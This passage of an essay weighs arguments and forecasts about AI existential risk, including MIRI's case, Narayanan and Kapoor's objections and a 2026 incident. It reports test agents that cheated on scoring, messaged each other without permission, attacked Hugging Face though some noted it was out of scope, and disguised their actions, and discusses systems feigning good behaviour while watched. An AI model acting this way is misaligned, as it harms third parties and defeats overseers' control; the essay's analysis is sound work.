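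The number of steps also matters, because for all five together to have a probability above 90%, each must have a probability of about 98%, assuming the earlier ones are true. A reader who gives each step 80% gets 33% for all five. Her estimate of the total risk could be higher, since a catastrophe might happen in some other way even if one step fails. MIRI is right that nobody needs to predict the final events leading to a catastrophe, but its confidence that one will happen depends on the early steps in the argument.

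### Do the probabilities mean anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to all such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate the probability of an event is to count similar cases, as car insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor think no past event is similar enough, because we can't learn from the extinction of animals or the Industrial Revolution whether people could lose control of a superintelligence. Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Scientists can do both for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, know how the frequency of impacts changes with size, and can calculate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has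 a reliable theory of how AI will progress or how governments will respond to it.

That leaves personal judgement, which people may trust if the forecaster has a good record. But a record of predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction, and an ordinary record wouldn't show whether the forecaster tends to exaggerate rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, it would take about a hundred million forecasts on one common scoring rule and about a trillion on another.

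They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. They don't object to the forecasts as academic work, but they think a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that "a forecaster felt that it was 10%" doesn't provide one.

This is a strong argument against treating 3% or 90% as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. A reader replied below the essay that the same uncertainty means the risk could also be high. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably make existential risk worse, but that is also a judgement about probabilities that nobody can check against a record. They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also do some good if it is high.

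*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes a stronger claim from their book *AI Snake Oil*, that the whole idea of estimating this probability "is not meaningful". That is harder to accept, because an official who does nothing is acting as if the probability is low. The same paper describes how several members of Congress and Governor Gavin Newsom opposed a Californian AI bill because it dealt with harms that nobody had yet observed. Waiting to observe the harm cannot work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to use the evidence.

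### How far do forecasters disagree?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament in late 2022 and published the results in 2023. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor give these results:

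| | A quarter of the group gave this or less | Median | A quarter gave this or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Almost zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The median AI expert's figure is about eight times the median superforecaster's. Everyone was forecasting the same outcome, so the gap didn't come from having different consequences in mind. Few of them changed their minds, although the institute paid people for persuading others. In a follow-up study, the institute found that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI. For example, two people may agree about what a future system could do but disagree about whether governments usually deal with a new danger in time.

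MIRI's figure, which looks very different from all of these, isn't directly comparable with them because it assumes that governments don't intervene. Someone who saw only a 5% chance that a superintelligence would be built this century without a strong government response, and who accepted MIRI's 90% for that case, would put the risk from that case at 4.5%.

The tournament took place before most of today's AI systems existed, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. The 2026 survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is more recent, but its figures can't simply replace the tournament's because it covered only five years and counted disasters far smaller than extinction. Someone could answer 10% and still think extinction extremely unlikely.

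Even such a wide range of estimates can be enough for some decisions. Suppose that better monitoring of AI companies would be justified if the risk of extinction were above 0.1%. The median forecasters in both groups would support it. If a ban on the most advanced research were justified only above 5%, the superforecasters would mostly oppose it and the AI experts would be divided. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* takes a middle position of this kind, advising policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks from AI, but also to understand existential risk and develop protection as systems approach human abilities.

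### Is it a speculative risk?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk". Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an advanced system does enormous harm by acting against its developers' or users' intentions. They call the risk speculative because nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and further research could settle the question. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and more measurements showed that it would miss. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because no observation made today could settle whether it will happen.

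They doubt that the risk from misalignment is real for two reasons. First, organisations usually trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well at minor ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible steals them, its owners will switch it off long before anyone lets it run a factory. Second, barriers outside the AI system, such as financial controls and the security of power grids, can stop an attack whoever or whatever is behind it.

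They know that a system might behave well only until it had enough power to stop pretending, but they regard this as an engineering problem, since developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to help detect deception. MIRI thinks that no test of a system that can't take over will show what it would do if it could. Suppose a safe system would pass a test 99% of the time, and a dangerous one that behaves well while watched would pass 95% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking the system is as likely to be dangerous as safe should still put the chance of danger at 49% after it passes. She needs a test that dangerous systems often fail, and the two sides disagree about whether anyone will have one in time.

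Calling a risk speculative therefore describes the kind of uncertainty involved, but not the size of the risk or how long the uncertainty will last. Astronomers paid attention to YR4 even though the true risk might have been zero. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that speculative risks can be set apart and given lower priority. *AI is not normal technology* instead argues that events have disproved, or will soon disprove, some of the predictions in *AI as Normal Technology* about AI's ability at forecasting and persuasion. If so, the case that AI will stay close to human ability is weaker, but this is not evidence about what goals a more capable system would have.

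Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that build resilience, which means improving people's ability to limit and recover from harm. Many of their recommendations, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help on either view. They also recommend, more cautiously, making powerful models widely available, and they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They can't justify that recommendation without some view about how likely a superintelligence is, even if they never state a percentage.

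*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay, accepts that precaution is sometimes justified but argues that it needs a stronger case when nobody has demonstrated the harm. The essay is mainly about people misusing AI. Two months later, there was more evidence about what AI systems might do without anyone misusing them.

### Lists based on imagined failures

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe make a different objection, to how researchers decide what the problems are. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential list from 2016, used an imaginary cleaning robot as its main example. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe compared the list with failures of real systems. They found that its vocabulary fitted a range of these failures, but that a fuller account had to include the people and organisations around the technology. Researchers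 who start from the robot will consider accidents such as knocking over a vase, but may overlook organisational questions such as who reads the complaints.

Real failures reveal only the dangers that have already appeared, so studying them would have been little help to the divers of the 1970s. A list of imagined failures can include something that hasn't happened yet, though it may also include things that never will. When an accident happens, researchers can compare it with the list.

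### What AI agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and use weaknesses in software. It ran many copies of them as agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, investigated what the agents did, together with a researcher from another group, Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had managed to communicate, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

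No person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. The program didn't check, so the attack gained them nothing. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Some agents noted that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task and attacked it anyway.

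OpenAI identifies four patterns that contributed. The agents cheated to get a better score, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted one another's goals. The models also had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, because the company wanted to measure everything they could do.

The investigation had limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long records to examine, so it left much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but METR states that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

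The Hugging Face incident wasn't the only one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more involving agents at the major AI companies. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions two that came to light later, one in May involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and one in June involving an Australian government health portal. It warns that similar incidents may go unreported, so the known count may be too low.

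### Which of these hazards had people already listed?

Researchers had listed the main problems. The 2016 list, which used an imaginary robot as its example, included "reward hacking", or cheating to get a better score. In an example OpenAI gives from about the same time, a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race.

MIRI had predicted that persistent systems would seek resources and influence because these are useful for almost any final goal. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, had run exercises in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at an AI company. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, it reports that monitoring and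 response lagged well behind what the models could do in these exercises.

Narayanan and Kapoor had also discussed the boat race. They expected that agents trained to maximise a single score would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended real situations. The July agents were both ineffective and dangerous, since they broke into another company and gained no points by it.

The incident also tests Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a system has to behave well in minor matters before people trust it with important ones. An internal OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the company's security staff closed some of the gaps and restarted the tests. The warning came early, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the leaders responsible for the response to the outage didn't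 know about the agents' messages or understand their significance. In Narayanan and Kapoor's favour, the incident happened in a test and not in a product that customers relied on, and OpenAI later isolated the main model and delayed further training.

Raji and Dobbe's objection looks sound here. "Reward hacking" was on the list for ten years, just as "human error" was before Three Mile Island, but neither heading described how a warning might fail to reach the right people. The imagined list still had some use, because it gave the investigators a name for what they found.

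### What do the incidents show about catastrophe?

The July attack confirms that AI agents can get round the controls meant to contain them, cooperate without permission and damage a third party's security, all without a person directing them. This is a smaller hazard than the one MIRI describes.

Observers disagree about what the incident implies. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* argues that events are bearing out arguments that were once theoretical, while accepting that the incidents did no significant damage. Two other commentaries, judging by their titles, treat it as a more familiar kind of failure: Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) and *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* from Recorded Future, a security company. These descriptions are compatible. Poor oversight can explain why the agents got out without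 explaining why they tried to, and why they tried matters more if later systems are harder to contain.

How much the attack should change someone's mind depends on what each side would have predicted. Suppose a reader gives MIRI's view a 10% chance of being right. If such an incident was 90% likely by 2026 under that view and only 30% likely under the opposing view, she should raise her 10% to 25%. But the opposing view also allows for careless companies and agents that cheat. If the incident was 80% likely under the opposing view, she should raise her 10% only to 11%. Supporters of either view can easily claim afterwards that they expected the incident, so predictions written down in advance are much better evidence.

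Several of MIRI's steps remain untested. As far as anyone can tell from their reasoning, the agents were trying to get a better score on one test, not lasting control over anything. They often hindered one another. The attack does not show that a system could defeat a determined attempt to shut it down. However, the agents did try to hide what they were doing. METR found that an agent had disguised its actions in about 7% of the records it examined, though all the cases it saw were small.

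The number of AI incidents is a poor basis for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Unlike with asteroids, nobody knows how the frequency of incidents changes with their size, or whether the largest would have the same causes as the small ones. If catastrophes would grow out of failures like July's, people can reduce the danger by learning from each incident. But if MIRI is right that a much more capable system would behave well until it was sure of winning, the incidents people can study will come from systems that weren't capable enough to do this, and the lessons may not apply to one that is.
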